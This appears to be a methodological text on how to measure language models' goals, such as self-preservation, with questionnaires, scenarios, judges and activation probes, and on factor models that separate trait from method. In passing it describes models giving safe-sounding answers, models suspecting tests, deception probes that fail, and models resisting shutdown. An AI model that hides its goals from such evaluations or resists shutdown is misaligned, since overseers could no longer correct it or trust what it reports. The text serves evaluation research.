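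The same two means show whether respondents differ more in the trait or in bias. Differences in the trait move the forward and reverse means in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Their correlation is therefore negative when the trait varies more and positive when the bias varies more. When random error is negligible, the share of the means' variance that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2.

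Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 language models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated at −.82 among people and +.68 among models, which puts the share of variance due to response bias at 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations among the other models were still between .55 and .74.

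These shares describe how respondents differ from each other, not what makes up any one answer. The models all scored near the midpoint on all five traits. When respondents differ this little on a trait, even a modest bias can account for most of the difference between them.

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the 46 open-weight models (1 to 70 billion parameters), the size of the bias correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at −.14 to −.25, and no correlation was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their bias was similar to a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

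Acquiescence can't explain the pattern, because some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found no general habit of agreeing. Braun reworded two-option questions about legal texts as yes/no questions. In English, all five models then chose the equivalent of the second option more often, by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no" even when "no" means agreement.

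The counts for one wording fit that conclusion poorly. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed with that option. It answered "no" 1,390 times. All five models answered "no" to this question less often than their neutral answers implied. They may have favoured the first option in the neutral version because it came first. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

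### How bias produces high consistency

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, which is how strongly its items correlate after the scores on reverse-keyed items are reversed. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* is *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in each answer, bias for 50% and random error for 40%. Two forward-keyed items share both the trait and the bias, so they correlate at .60. Ten such items have an alpha of .94, which most researchers would consider excellent, even though bias accounts for five times as much of the variance in each answer as the trait does.

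If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed, the researcher flips those answers before scoring. A forward and a reverse item then still share the trait, but the bias has opposite signs in the two, so they correlate at .10 − .50 = −.40. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 correlate at .60 and 25 at −.40. The average correlation is .04, and alpha drops to .32. Yet the total score is a much better measure of the trait, because the bias cancels out across the two sets of items. The trait accounts for 71% of the variance of the total, compared with 16% when all the items are forward-keyed.

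Meyer and colleagues found results much like those in this example. They added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, including tasks in which a respondent chooses between lotteries. Lottery tasks are reverse-keyed by making the risky option A in some items and B in others. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of .61 and alphas of .85 to .96. On balanced measures, the average correlation fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −.52. Across all 29 measures, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with consistency at −.95 for models and −.41 for people. A behavioural task can therefore have the same problem as a questionnaire if the answer that indicates the goal always has the same label.

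### Labels, positions and the choice of options

A preference for a label is different from a preference for a position in the list. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to choose among arbitrary codes such as ZK and RV, where any answer was acceptable. One version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared. Grok 3 picked the first option all 50 times, whatever its code. Across 59 model versions, choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests of label preference. Models favoured the first option in 266 cases and avoided it in 211.

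Some changes that look like label effects are random error. When Satla and Nagaraj relabelled the options in 50 reasoning questions, GPT-4o changed 11 of its answers, but it also changed four when they repeated the same prompt. Its accuracy stayed at 39 out of 50 because five answers became wrong and five became right. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates a stable preference for certain letters from a general tendency to switch answers. Correcting for the letter preference reduced the skew in the answers but barely changed how often answers switched.

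The stable preference is the bigger problem of the two for comparisons between models. *GYROval* (2026) points out that if the answer of interest is always in the same position, each model's preference for that position adds a constant to its score. If "resist the shutdown" is always option A, models that favor the letter A will look self-preserving every time the test is repeated.

Yes/no questions raise a similar problem. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked models whether a household should vote for cleaner water at various levels of tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in every draw, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When they asked instead for the maximum tax, for a household with a higher income, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year. Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of "yes" and "no", so they could not rule out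 that a bias towards "yes" produced the uniform votes.

Leaving out an answer option can affect results as much as reordering the options. *Mind the Gap* measured how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It derived stated preferences from abstract comparisons between two values and revealed preferences from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. It then varied whether the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", excluded those answers from the rankings, and correlated each model's two rankings across the 16 values.

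| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The correlation in the middle row is probably higher because it leaves out comparisons in which the model had no clear preference and a forced answer was close to arbitrary. In the last row, many models answered the dilemmas neutrally so often that few decisive choices remained to rank. A correlation near zero is then little evidence of whether stated and revealed preferences conflict.

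The response format also affected whether more capable models showed better agreement between the two rankings. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the rank correlation between capability and agreement was .58 when only the stated preferences allowed neutral answers, −.20 when both rankings used forced choices, and −.04 when both allowed neutral answers. The format with the highest agreement is not necessarily the correct one, because "depends" may accurately describe a model whose priorities vary with the situation.

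### Socially desirable answers

Balanced keying does not remove the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A model that has learned to sound safe will disagree with "I want to keep running" and agree with "I don't mind being switched off". Its mean agreement falls for items like the first and rises for items like the second, as it would if the model had little self-preservation. Meyer and colleagues note that their method therefore counts social desirability as part of the trait.

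Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured this error by comparing models' answers under two instructions. They had nine models play 50 characters with known Big Five profiles, and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, telling the models to make a good impression produced a statistically significant shift towards the desirable answer in all 45 combinations of model and trait.

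The researchers then paired statements about different traits, roughly matched for desirability, and asked which one described the character better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts were still significant. The paired format recovered the characters' intended profiles somewhat less well, though it also collected only half as many answers. The experiment shows how far models can shift their answers when told to impress, but not how much they do so without that instruction.

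In a forced-choice test of goals, test writers would need to pair statements that sound equally bad, such as one about self-preservation and one about seeking approval. They would also have to score the choices with a suitable statistical model. If they only counted how often a language model chose each goal, a high score on one goal would force a low score on another. The scores would then be negatively correlated even if the goals themselves were not.

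### The wording of the prompt

Prompts that mean the same thing can produce different answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of switching between equivalent prompts with the effect of what they wanted to measure. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, five distinct characters to play. They also wrote or collected five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the character description, task instruction, questionnaire item and answer symbols. Combining the characters with all the versions gave 5 × 5⁴ = 3,125 prompts for each item.

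For each prompt, the researchers recorded the model's probability for each of the five answers. They measured the distance between two prompts' distributions as the average number of scale points that probability must move to turn one into the other. Between prompts with the same meaning, the average distance was about half a point to one point on the five-point scale. Changing the task instruction or the answer symbols generally had a larger effect than paraphrasing the item or the character's description.

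To compare wording with character, Schwager and colleagues calculated an artifact share:

artifact share = variation explained by the four wording parts ÷ (variation explained by the four wording parts + variation explained by the character)

If the wording parts explain 30% of the variation and the character explains 20%, the artifact share is 60%. On a Big Five questionnaire, some items had artifact shares above 50% even in the largest models. On a questionnaire about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, the median share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

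The artifact share depends on how much the characters differ. The researchers took their characters from a general collection, and short descriptions of hobbies and habits may contain little about manipulativeness. Characters that differed more sharply would produce a lower share, even if the models and wording effects stayed the same. The share also leaves out interactions, such as an instruction that affects only one character. The researchers did not test larger models.

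### Judges that share errors

Many behavioural tests rely on language models to score what another model did. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at .39 on average. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is then:

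effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average error correlation)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at .39 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2, independent judges, and adding more judges at this correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, but they would still make the judges agree with one another for reasons that people don't share.

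Neither a better judge nor a different type of judge fully solves the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that bias towards padded answers was .55 in a small judge and about .13 in the strongest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes correlated errors even between language models and specialised scoring models. Shared errors may also explain why the judges in Contreras's study agreed with self-reports of responsiveness more closely than people did.

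### Probes that track something else

Researchers train a probe on two sets of examples, and if the sets differ in more than one way, the probe may track the wrong difference. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that probes for truth were partly tracking whether a model had followed its instructions, because true answers usually follow instructions too.

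To separate truth from compliance with instructions, researchers asked simple questions with a formatting rule. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. They measured how often a probe gave the true answer a higher score than the false one, where 1 is perfect and .5 is chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, this rate was between .03 and .39 for all but one of the existing probes, so they usually gave the false answer the higher score. The exception had a rate of .96, but it performed far below chance on other tests.

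The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions with instructions to answer falsely. It scored 1.00 on the formatting test and .98 when the model played a character with false beliefs. But passing such tests doesn't prove that a probe tracks truth. In Gemma 4, one of the older probes scored nearly perfectly on all three tests for confounding features, but only .17 on true and false answers given in character.

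Probes for deception have similar problems. The probes described in *Position* (2026) often flagged honest text, such as sarcasm or recited falsehoods. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise instructions to deceive did not consistently detect actual lies in a game. A probe for avoiding shutdown could similarly respond to any mention of deletion. To check this, researchers could compare the probe's scores on texts in which an agent discusses its deletion and cooperates with its scores on texts in which an agent avoids shutdown without mentioning it.

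### Varying the method separately from the goal

Researchers can estimate a method error only if their design varies it independently of the trait. When every item is forward-keyed, the trait and a bias toward agreeing both raise the score, so more data from the same items can't separate them.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. Internal consistency was .522 for its verdicts and .523 for the error-free verdicts. With only one judge and one prompt, the coefficient mainly reflected how the researcher had built the set of answers and could not be used to detect the judge's errors. Estimating those errors requires correct verdicts for comparison, or several judges or prompts.

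For a study of self-preservation, the rule leads to the following choices.

| Possible error | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Leaning towards one end of the scale | Make half the items reverse-keyed |
| Preferring a label or position | Change the labels and the order separately, so that the self-preserving option takes every label and place |
| Giving desirable answers | Pair statements that are equally desirable, or compare instructions to be honest and to impress |
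| Reacting to the wording | Give every model the same full set of paraphrases |
| Failing to act, for reasons unrelated to the goal | Let the agent protect itself by acting in some scenarios and by doing nothing in others |
| Errors shared by judges | Have people score a sample as well |
| A probe that tracks another feature | Test it on texts in which the feature and the goal point in opposite directions |

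A design of this kind can also reveal stable differences that are not response bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness and morality, with five repetitions. Because every model rated the same words, the researchers could separate four sources of variation: the word itself, a model's general tendency to rate high or low, its specific reaction to a given word, and random error. The specific reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. A model's reactions on one quality were also easier to predict from its own reactions on the others than from those of different models.

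Such a remainder is stable, but it need not be a single construct. Meyer and colleagues' equation assumes that forward and reverse items measure the same trait. Suppose instead that the forward items measure a wish to continue (*θ*₁) and the reverse items measure resistance to human control (*θ*₂). The trait estimate is then their average, (*θ*₁ + *θ*₂) ÷ 2, and the bias estimate is *b* + (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) ÷ 2, so part of what looks like response bias is a real difference between two goals.

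If those two goals were unrelated and there was no response bias, the correlation between the forward and reverse means would be zero, and the formula would give a bias share of 50%. Unrelated traits can't easily explain the personality results, because correlations of .61 to .81 without bias would require the forward and reverse items to measure strongly opposed traits. In a questionnaire about goals, a correlation near zero could come from response bias or from a second construct.

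## Latent variable models that separate trait, method and error

Balancing a questionnaire or swapping option labels removes only the errors that researchers already suspect. A multitrait-multimethod matrix also reflects method effects that nobody thought of, but Campbell and Fiske's criteria don't show how large those effects are. *Methodology Review* (Schmitt and Stults, 1986) lists early critics' further complaints that the criteria don't separate method effects from random error, and that they depend on the unstated assumptions that a method affects all traits equally and that different methods are unrelated. Confirmatory factor analysis deals with these problems by estimating how much of each score comes from a trait, a method and random error.

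### Confirmatory factor analysis

A factor model is a set of equations that treats each observed score as a weighted sum of factors plus random error. In exploratory factor analysis, which Contreras used to find five groups of questionnaire items, researchers use the data to work out which indicators go with which factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the grouping in advance and test whether it fits the data.

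Suppose three scenario scores for self-preservation share only one factor, with loadings *a*, *b* and *c*. As in Contreras's test for a single factor, each correlation is the product of the two scores' loadings. If the correlations are *ab* = .48, *ac* = .42 and *bc* = .56, then *a*² = .48 × .42 ÷ .56 = .36, so *a* = .6, *b* = .8 and *c* = .7.

Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so the model fits perfectly and can't be tested. A fourth score adds one loading but three correlations. If it correlates at .30 with the first score, whose loading is .6, its own loading must be .30 ÷ .6 = .5. The model then predicts that it correlates at .40 with the second score and .35 with the third. Either prediction could be wrong, and these two testable predictions correspond to the model's two degrees of freedom.

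In larger models, researchers count the distinct variances and covariances of the scores and subtract the number of parameters they need to estimate. A covariance is a correlation before standardisation. The equations produce an implied covariance matrix for any set of parameter values, and a program adjusts the values until this matrix is as close as possible to the observed one.

The chi-square statistic (χ²) combines the remaining mismatch with the sample size. If the factor model is right, χ² is on average about equal to the degrees of freedom (df). The same mismatch produces a larger χ² in a larger sample, so researchers also report two indices that depend less on sample size:

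- RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) ÷ (df × (*N* − 1))], where *N* is the number of subjects
- CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) ÷ (baseline χ² − baseline df)

By convention, a model fits well if its RMSEA is below .05 and its CFI is above .95. Suppose a factor model has a χ² of 32 with 12 degrees of freedom in a sample of 201, and the baseline model, in which all the scores are uncorrelated, has a χ² of 236 with 36 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA is √(20 ÷ 2,400), or .09, and the CFI is 1 − 20 ÷ 200, or .90, so the fit is poor by both standards.

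Contreras fitted a confirmatory model to the 30 top items of the questionnaire for language models, six for each factor, and obtained a CFI of .813, well below the usual threshold. CFI tends to fall as the number of indicators per factor rises, so the result doesn't refute the five factors. Because all 30 items came from one questionnaire, the model could not separate traits from the method.

### The trait-method equation

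With several methods, researchers can give each score two factors:

score = *a* × trait + *b* × method + random error

Here *a* is the trait loading, *b* is the method loading, and all scores and factors have a variance of 1. The usual assumptions are that traits are unrelated to methods and that errors are unrelated to everything else.

To find the correlation between two scores, multiply their equations term by term and average over subjects. Every product that pairs a trait with a method averages to zero, as does every product that contains an error. Two terms remain:

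correlation = *a*₁*a*₂ × (correlation between the traits) + *b*₁*b*₂ × (correlation between the methods)

Each trait and each method correlates perfectly with itself. If φ is the correlation between two different traits and ψ is the correlation between two different methods, each kind of cell in the matrix has its own formula.

| Cells | Implied value |
|---|---|
| Reliability | *a*² + *b*² |
| Same trait, different methods | *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂ψ |
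| Different traits, same method | *a*₁*a*₂φ + *b*₁*b*₂ |
| Different traits, different methods | *a*₁*a*₂φ + *b*₁*b*₂ψ |

For example, suppose a questionnaire score loads .5 on self-preservation and .7 on its method, and a scenario score loads .8 on self-preservation and .3 on its method. If the methods are unrelated, the two scores correlate at .5 × .8 = .40. If the methods correlate at .3, the correlation between the scores rises to .40 + .7 × .3 × .3, or about .46, although neither score measures self-preservation any better.

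Papers usually write all these formulas as one matrix equation:

Σ = Λ_T Φ_T Λ_T′ + Λ_M Φ_M Λ_M′ + Θ

Σ is the implied covariance matrix. The Λ matrices hold the loadings on traits (T) and methods (M), the Φ matrices hold the correlations among traits and among methods, and Θ holds the error variances.

### Four versions of the model

The most general version has **correlated traits and correlated methods**. In the running example, with three goals and three methods, it has 9 trait loadings, 9 method loadings, 9 error variances, 3 correlations between traits and 3 between methods, for a total of 33 parameters. The nine scores have 9 variances and 36 covariances. Subtracting the 33 parameters from these 45 observed values leaves 12 degrees of freedom.

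A version with **uncorrelated methods** sets the three correlations between methods to zero. This makes estimation easier but can mislead if questionnaires and model judges share a bias. Scores for different goals will then correlate across the two methods, and the factor model can fit those correlations only by raising the estimated correlations between goals.

The version with **correlated uniquenesses** has no method factors. A uniqueness is the part of a score that the trait factor doesn't explain, and this version lets the uniquenesses of scores from the same method correlate. Marsh and Bailey (1991) point out in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* that with three traits, it is generally equivalent to the uncorrelated-methods version. With more traits it is more flexible, so a single method can distort different groups of traits in different ways. For example,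 with five traits and three methods, it has 30 correlations between uniquenesses, while the uncorrelated-methods version has 15 method loadings.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the uniqueness contains both random error and the stable effect of the method. Researchers therefore can't tell how much each contributes, and they may underestimate the reliability of the scores.

In *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, Eid (2000) proposed a version with one fewer method factor than there are methods. Researchers choose one method as the reference and compare the others with it.

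| Version | Parameters | Degrees of freedom | Treatment of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated methods | 33 | 12 | One factor per method; factors may correlate |
| Uncorrelated methods | 30 | 15 | One factor per method; factors are unrelated |
| Correlated uniquenesses | 30 | 15 | No factors; leftover parts of scores from one method may correlate |
| Reference method | 28 | 17 | No factor for the reference; the others may correlate |

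The right choice depends partly on what the methods are. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) distinguishes interchangeable methods, such as students picked at random to rate a professor, from structurally different ones, such as the professor's own rating and the department head's. It recommends unrelated method factors with the same loadings for every method when the methods are interchangeable, and Eid's version when they are structurally different. Random paraphrases of one question are close to interchangeable, but questionnaires, behavioural scenarios and activation readouts are structurally different, so Eid's version suits the running example.

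### Behaviour as the reference method

Eid's model uses each measure's true score, meaning its average over unlimited repetitions. If behaviour is the reference method, the trait factor for self-preservation is the true score on the self-preservation scenarios. The model then splits the questionnaire's true score into the part that the behavioural true score predicts and a remainder, which it assigns to the questionnaire's method factor.

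Suppose the self-report for self-preservation loads .5 on the behavioural trait factor and .7 on the method factor. Of its variance, .25 is shared with behaviour, .49 comes from the method factor and .26 is random error. Its reliability is .25 + .49 = .74, so it shares .25 ÷ .74, or about 34%, of its reliable variance with behaviour. Eid calls this share the consistency and the other 66% the method specificity.

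The square root of .34 is .58, which is also the correlation between self-report and behaviour after correction for attenuation, so for a single goal Eid's model gives the same information as Spearman's formula. The method factor is useful when there are several goals, because it represents what the questionnaire adds to all of them in the same way. If the remainders for self-preservation, approval and task completion have little in common, one method factor won't fit, and a general answering habit can't explain why the questionnaire differs from behaviour.

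In the invented matrix, the goal produced half the reliable variance of every score (.36 of .72), so the 34% is not the share of the self-report that comes from the goal. The scenarios had their own method effects, so the true scores from the questionnaire and the scenarios correlated at only .50 and shared 25% of their variance. When behaviour is the reference, any distortion in the scenarios becomes part of the trait factor. For example, if all the scenarios share a template that makes some language models suspect a test, the trait factor will partly measure that suspicion.

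The result also depends on which method is the reference. Suppose the true scores for self-preservation correlate at .58 between self-report and behaviour, .50 between behaviour and a probe, and .20 between self-report and the probe. Squaring each correlation gives the share of reliable variance that the two methods have in common.

| Reference | Self-report's share | Behaviour's share | Probe's share |
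|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 34% | – | 25% |
| Probe | 4% | 25% | – |
| Self-report | – | 34% | 4% |

One team could report that 66% of the self-report is specific to its method, and another that 96% is, from exactly the same data.

The choice of reference method can also affect how well the model fits. Eid reanalysed ratings of 80 managers by themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. With 17 degrees of freedom, χ² was 19.51 when self-ratings were the reference, 23.68 with supervisor ratings and 24.73 with subordinate ratings. The formula above gives RMSEAs of about .04, .07 and .08. Only the model with self-ratings as the reference meets the conventional threshold, but the chi-square test doesn't reject any of the three.

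In a second data set, on sunbathing, Eid had no clear theoretical reason to prefer one reference method, so Eid split the 531 participants into two random halves and chose the reference that fitted best in both. This protects against choosing a reference that happens to suit one sample, but a method can fit well as the reference without being the most valid measure.

Geiser and colleagues recommend choosing as the reference the method that theory suggests is most valid or has the most direct access to the construct. If theory doesn't help, they recommend the method that differs most from the others. These rules can conflict when the construct is a language model's goal. Behaviour is an obvious reference for a team that wants to know what an agent will do. But a team worried about hidden goals might prefer the activation readout, even though it is hard to show what a probe measures.

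### Failed and impossible solutions

The model with correlated traits and correlated methods is closest to Campbell and Fiske's original idea, but it often can't be estimated. Sometimes the estimation doesn't converge, and sometimes it gives impossible values, such as a negative error variance or a correlation above 1.

Marsh and Bailey measured how often this happens. They built 255 matrices from surveys of 1,556 American boys, who answered the same questions in four waves. They treated each wave as a method. They also simulated 180 matrices from known parameters so that they could check the estimates.

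| Version | Proper solutions, real data | Proper solutions, simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated methods | 24% | 22% |
| Uncorrelated methods | Not tested across the 255 matrices | 33% |
| Correlated uniquenesses | 99% | 96% |

Marsh and Bailey generated half of the simulated matrices with correlated uniquenesses, which favoured the correlated-uniqueness version. But the correlated-methods version also failed often on real data. It did best with large samples and many scores, and on the real data it usually worked when there were seven traits and four methods. When both the matrix and the sample were small, it failed for all the real matrices and 90% of the simulated ones.

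Brannick and Spector (1990), in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, fitted a model with correlated traits and correlated methods to 18 published matrices and found estimation problems in all but one. In their simulations, a trivial error in specifying a single parameter could keep the program from reaching a solution.

One reason is that the data may not determine how to divide the scores between traits and methods. At least two sets of parameters reproduce the correlations in the invented matrix (.36, .43 and .07) exactly.

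| | Related goals | Related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each score from the goal | .36 | .29 |
| Share from the method | .36 | .43 |
| Share from random error | .28 | .28 |
| Correlation between goals | .20 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods | 0 | .17 |

Every mixture between these two columns fits equally well, so no amount of data would be enough to tell whether the goals are related. This happens because all the scores have equal loadings. Real loadings are rarely exactly equal, so a single best solution may exist. But if the loadings are similar, very different solutions fit almost as well, and a little sampling error can give the best one impossible values.

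Changing the program to return only possible values doesn't fix this. In a 1989 paper, Marsh found that such changes tended to mask the symptoms. Marsh also warned that so-called method factors may not mainly reflect method effects. If they contain real differences in the traits, removing them would remove part of what researchers want to measure.

A solution without impossible values can still be misleading. Geiser and colleagues simulated data from structurally different methods and fitted models with a factor for every method and loadings that were all freely estimated. These models were more likely to have a method factor collapse, meaning that its loadings or variance could not be distinguished from zero. Common fit indices often failed to show that the model was wrong.

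When a method factor collapses, the trait factor comes to represent whatever that method measures. In the running example, if the scenario factor collapsed, the "self-preservation" factor would represent whatever the self-preservation scenarios measure, and the scenarios would become the reference method without anyone having chosen them.

### Several indicators for each goal and method

Many researchers recommend collecting several indicators for each combination of trait and method, a design that Marsh and Hocevar proposed in 1988. A team could divide its questionnaire items on self-preservation into three groups and do the same with its scenarios and probe readings. With three goals and three methods, this gives 27 scores instead of nine.

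The team first fits nine factors, one for each combination of goal and method, and lets each score load only on its own factor. This model has 27 loadings, 27 error variances and 36 correlations between factors, or 90 parameters in total. The 27 scores have 378 variances and covariances, which leaves 288 degrees of freedom. A model like this rarely has trouble converging, because it doesn't have to divide any score between two factors.

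With several indicators, researchers can also relax Eid's assumption that a method adds the same thing to every trait. In the version Geiser and colleagues describe, the questionnaire has a separate method factor for each goal, and the correlations among these factors show how similar the questionnaire's effects are across goals. In the invented matrix, for example, the parts of the questionnaire's true scores that the matching scenarios can't predict correlate at .87 between goals, so a single method factor is only an approximation.

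Adding indicators gives a better estimate of random error, but that wouldn't show which column in the table above is right, because both have the same amount of it. The indicators also have to differ enough from one another. If three groups of questions reuse the same sentences, the effect of those sentences will look like part of the factor.

### A matrix of latent correlations

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, fit one factor for every combination of trait and method, as above, rather than dividing scores between traits and methods. They then apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the correlations between the factors. These correlations are corrected for random error, provided that each factor has several indicators. The program also gives a standard error for any difference between them, so each criterion can be tested statistically.

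The study tried the procedure on 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The five traits were self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, achievement and aspirations. Five school subjects took the place of methods, so the study shows how the procedure's tests work but not how large method effects are.

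The measurement model had 25 factors and 300 correlations between them. It fitted well (CFI .957, RMSEA .027) once the researchers allowed extra correlations between negatively worded items and between items with parallel wording. It still fitted when they required all its parameters to be equal across the four countries (CFI .953, RMSEA .042).

Mathematics self-concept illustrates the tests. It correlated at .51 with physics self-concept and at .20 with extrinsic motivation in physics. The difference of .31 had a standard error of .012, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Mathematics self-concept correlated at .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics, .16 lower than with physics self-concept.

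| Latent correlations | Average |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different subjects | .43 |
| Different traits, same subject | .39 |
| Different traits, different subjects | .15 |

On average, correlations for the same trait were .28 higher than the baseline in the last row, but only .04 higher than the correlations between different traits within a subject. Both differences were statistically significant. With a sample of 180, the standard errors would be about ten times as large, and the difference of .04 would not be detectable.

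The traits also differ widely around the average of .04. Achievement scores correlated at .76 on average across subjects, but at only .15 with the other traits in the same subject. Self-concept scores correlated at .34 across subjects and at .51 with the other traits in the same subject, including .77 with intrinsic motivation. Self-concept therefore fails a criterion that the five traits pass on average. A team studying several goals should test each one separately.

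Marsh and colleagues also used the three averages to divide the variance of the 25 factors. The baseline of .15 is the share common to all of them. Subtracting it from the other two averages leaves .28 for the trait and .24 for the subject. The remaining .33 is specific to particular combinations of trait and subject. For example, a student may enjoy biology more than their general enjoyment of school or general attitude to biology would predict.

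The trait-method models described above add the effects of traits and methods and have no term for such combinations. In a model with one score per combination, this part would end up in the error term. Some of the .33 may be random error, because achievement and aspirations had only one indicator per subject. But the same problem could arise in research on goals. For example, a language model might resist shutdown only in scenarios where shutdown prevents it from finishing a task, and neither a general tendency towards self-preservation nor a general effect of scenarios would capture that.

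### Uses on language models

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have fitted a factor model with both trait and method factors to scores from language models. The closest studies use only parts of this approach.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 tests of AI systems. It examines whether benchmarks that researchers have assigned to the same concept rank language models more similarly than benchmarks assigned to different concepts. Its confidence intervals account for models from the same family tending to score similarly. But the study has no latent variables, and random error can lower the correlations it uses, which are between observed rankings.

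*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes evaluating language models with a grid whose four methods are a direct question, a paraphrase, a translation and a persona. These methods differ in the prompt but not in the kind of evidence they collect, so the grid would be a weak test of whether self-reports match behaviour.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared language models' self-reports with their behaviour. One of its analyses used regression to predict self-reported self-regulation from Big Five scores. Both measures came from questionnaires, so this analysis can't separate trait effects from method effects.

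In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared the factor structure of two personality questionnaires, meaning how their items group together, in people and in three language models. They doubted that questionnaires designed for humans measure the same traits in language models. Three models are far too few to estimate how models differ from one another.

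Contreras's study comes closest to having the right data, with self-reports, human ratings and ratings by model judges for five constructs. A full trait-method model of those 15 scores would have 58 parameters, and even one with three traits and three methods would have 33, but the study tested only 25 language models.

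## Bifactor models and the test for a single general factor

Researchers sometimes want to know only whether a set of scores has enough in common to justify adding them into a single total, and don't need to divide every score among traits, methods and error. Intelligence researchers have long asked this question, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They attribute the pattern to a general factor, a factor on which every score in the set loads.

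In 2026, researchers reported general factors for both the abilities and the "alignment" of language models (how well they behave by the standards of their developers and users). A bifactor model can test such claims by estimating how much variance all the scores share and how much only groups of scores share.

### Four structures for nine scores

Suppose a team now measures only self-preservation and has nine scores: three from questionnaires, three from sets of scenarios and three from probes. In a bifactor model, every score loads on the general factor and on one group factor:

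score = *a* × general factor + *b* × group factor + random error

All the factors are uncorrelated. In this example each group is a method, so the general factor represents what the three methods share and each group factor represents what its method adds. Two scores from the same method correlate at *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂, and two scores from different methods correlate at *a*₁*a*₂.

The team could also fit three simpler structures to the same 45 variances and covariances.

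| Structure | What each score contains besides random error | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | The general factor | 18 | 27 |
| Correlated factors | The factor for its group; these factors may correlate | 21 | 24 |
| Second-order | The factor for its group, which depends on a general factor | 21 | 24 |
| Bifactor | The general factor and an unrelated factor for its group | 27 | 18 |

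The second-order and bifactor structures both have a general factor, but in the second-order structure it affects scores only through the group factors. Suppose the scenario factor loads .8 on the general factor, and the part specific to scenarios has a weight of .6. A score that loads .9 on the scenario factor has a general loading of .9 × .8 = .72 and a specific loading of .9 × .6 = .54. A score that loads .5 has loadings of .40 and .30. The ratio of general to specific loadings is 4 to 3 for every scenario score, a restriction that psychologists call the proportionality constraint.

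A bifactor model has no such constraint, so one set of scenarios can mostly reflect self-preservation while another mostly reflects the scenario format. A bifactor model can therefore reproduce all the correlations that a second-order model can, and others.

This freedom requires enough scores. *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement* (Qiao, Chen and Ying, 2025) shows that the loadings are not unique if any factor has fewer than three scores, or if a general factor with group factors beneath it has fewer than seven. Nine scores in groups of three are only just enough, because each group has the minimum of three.

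### What a total score contains

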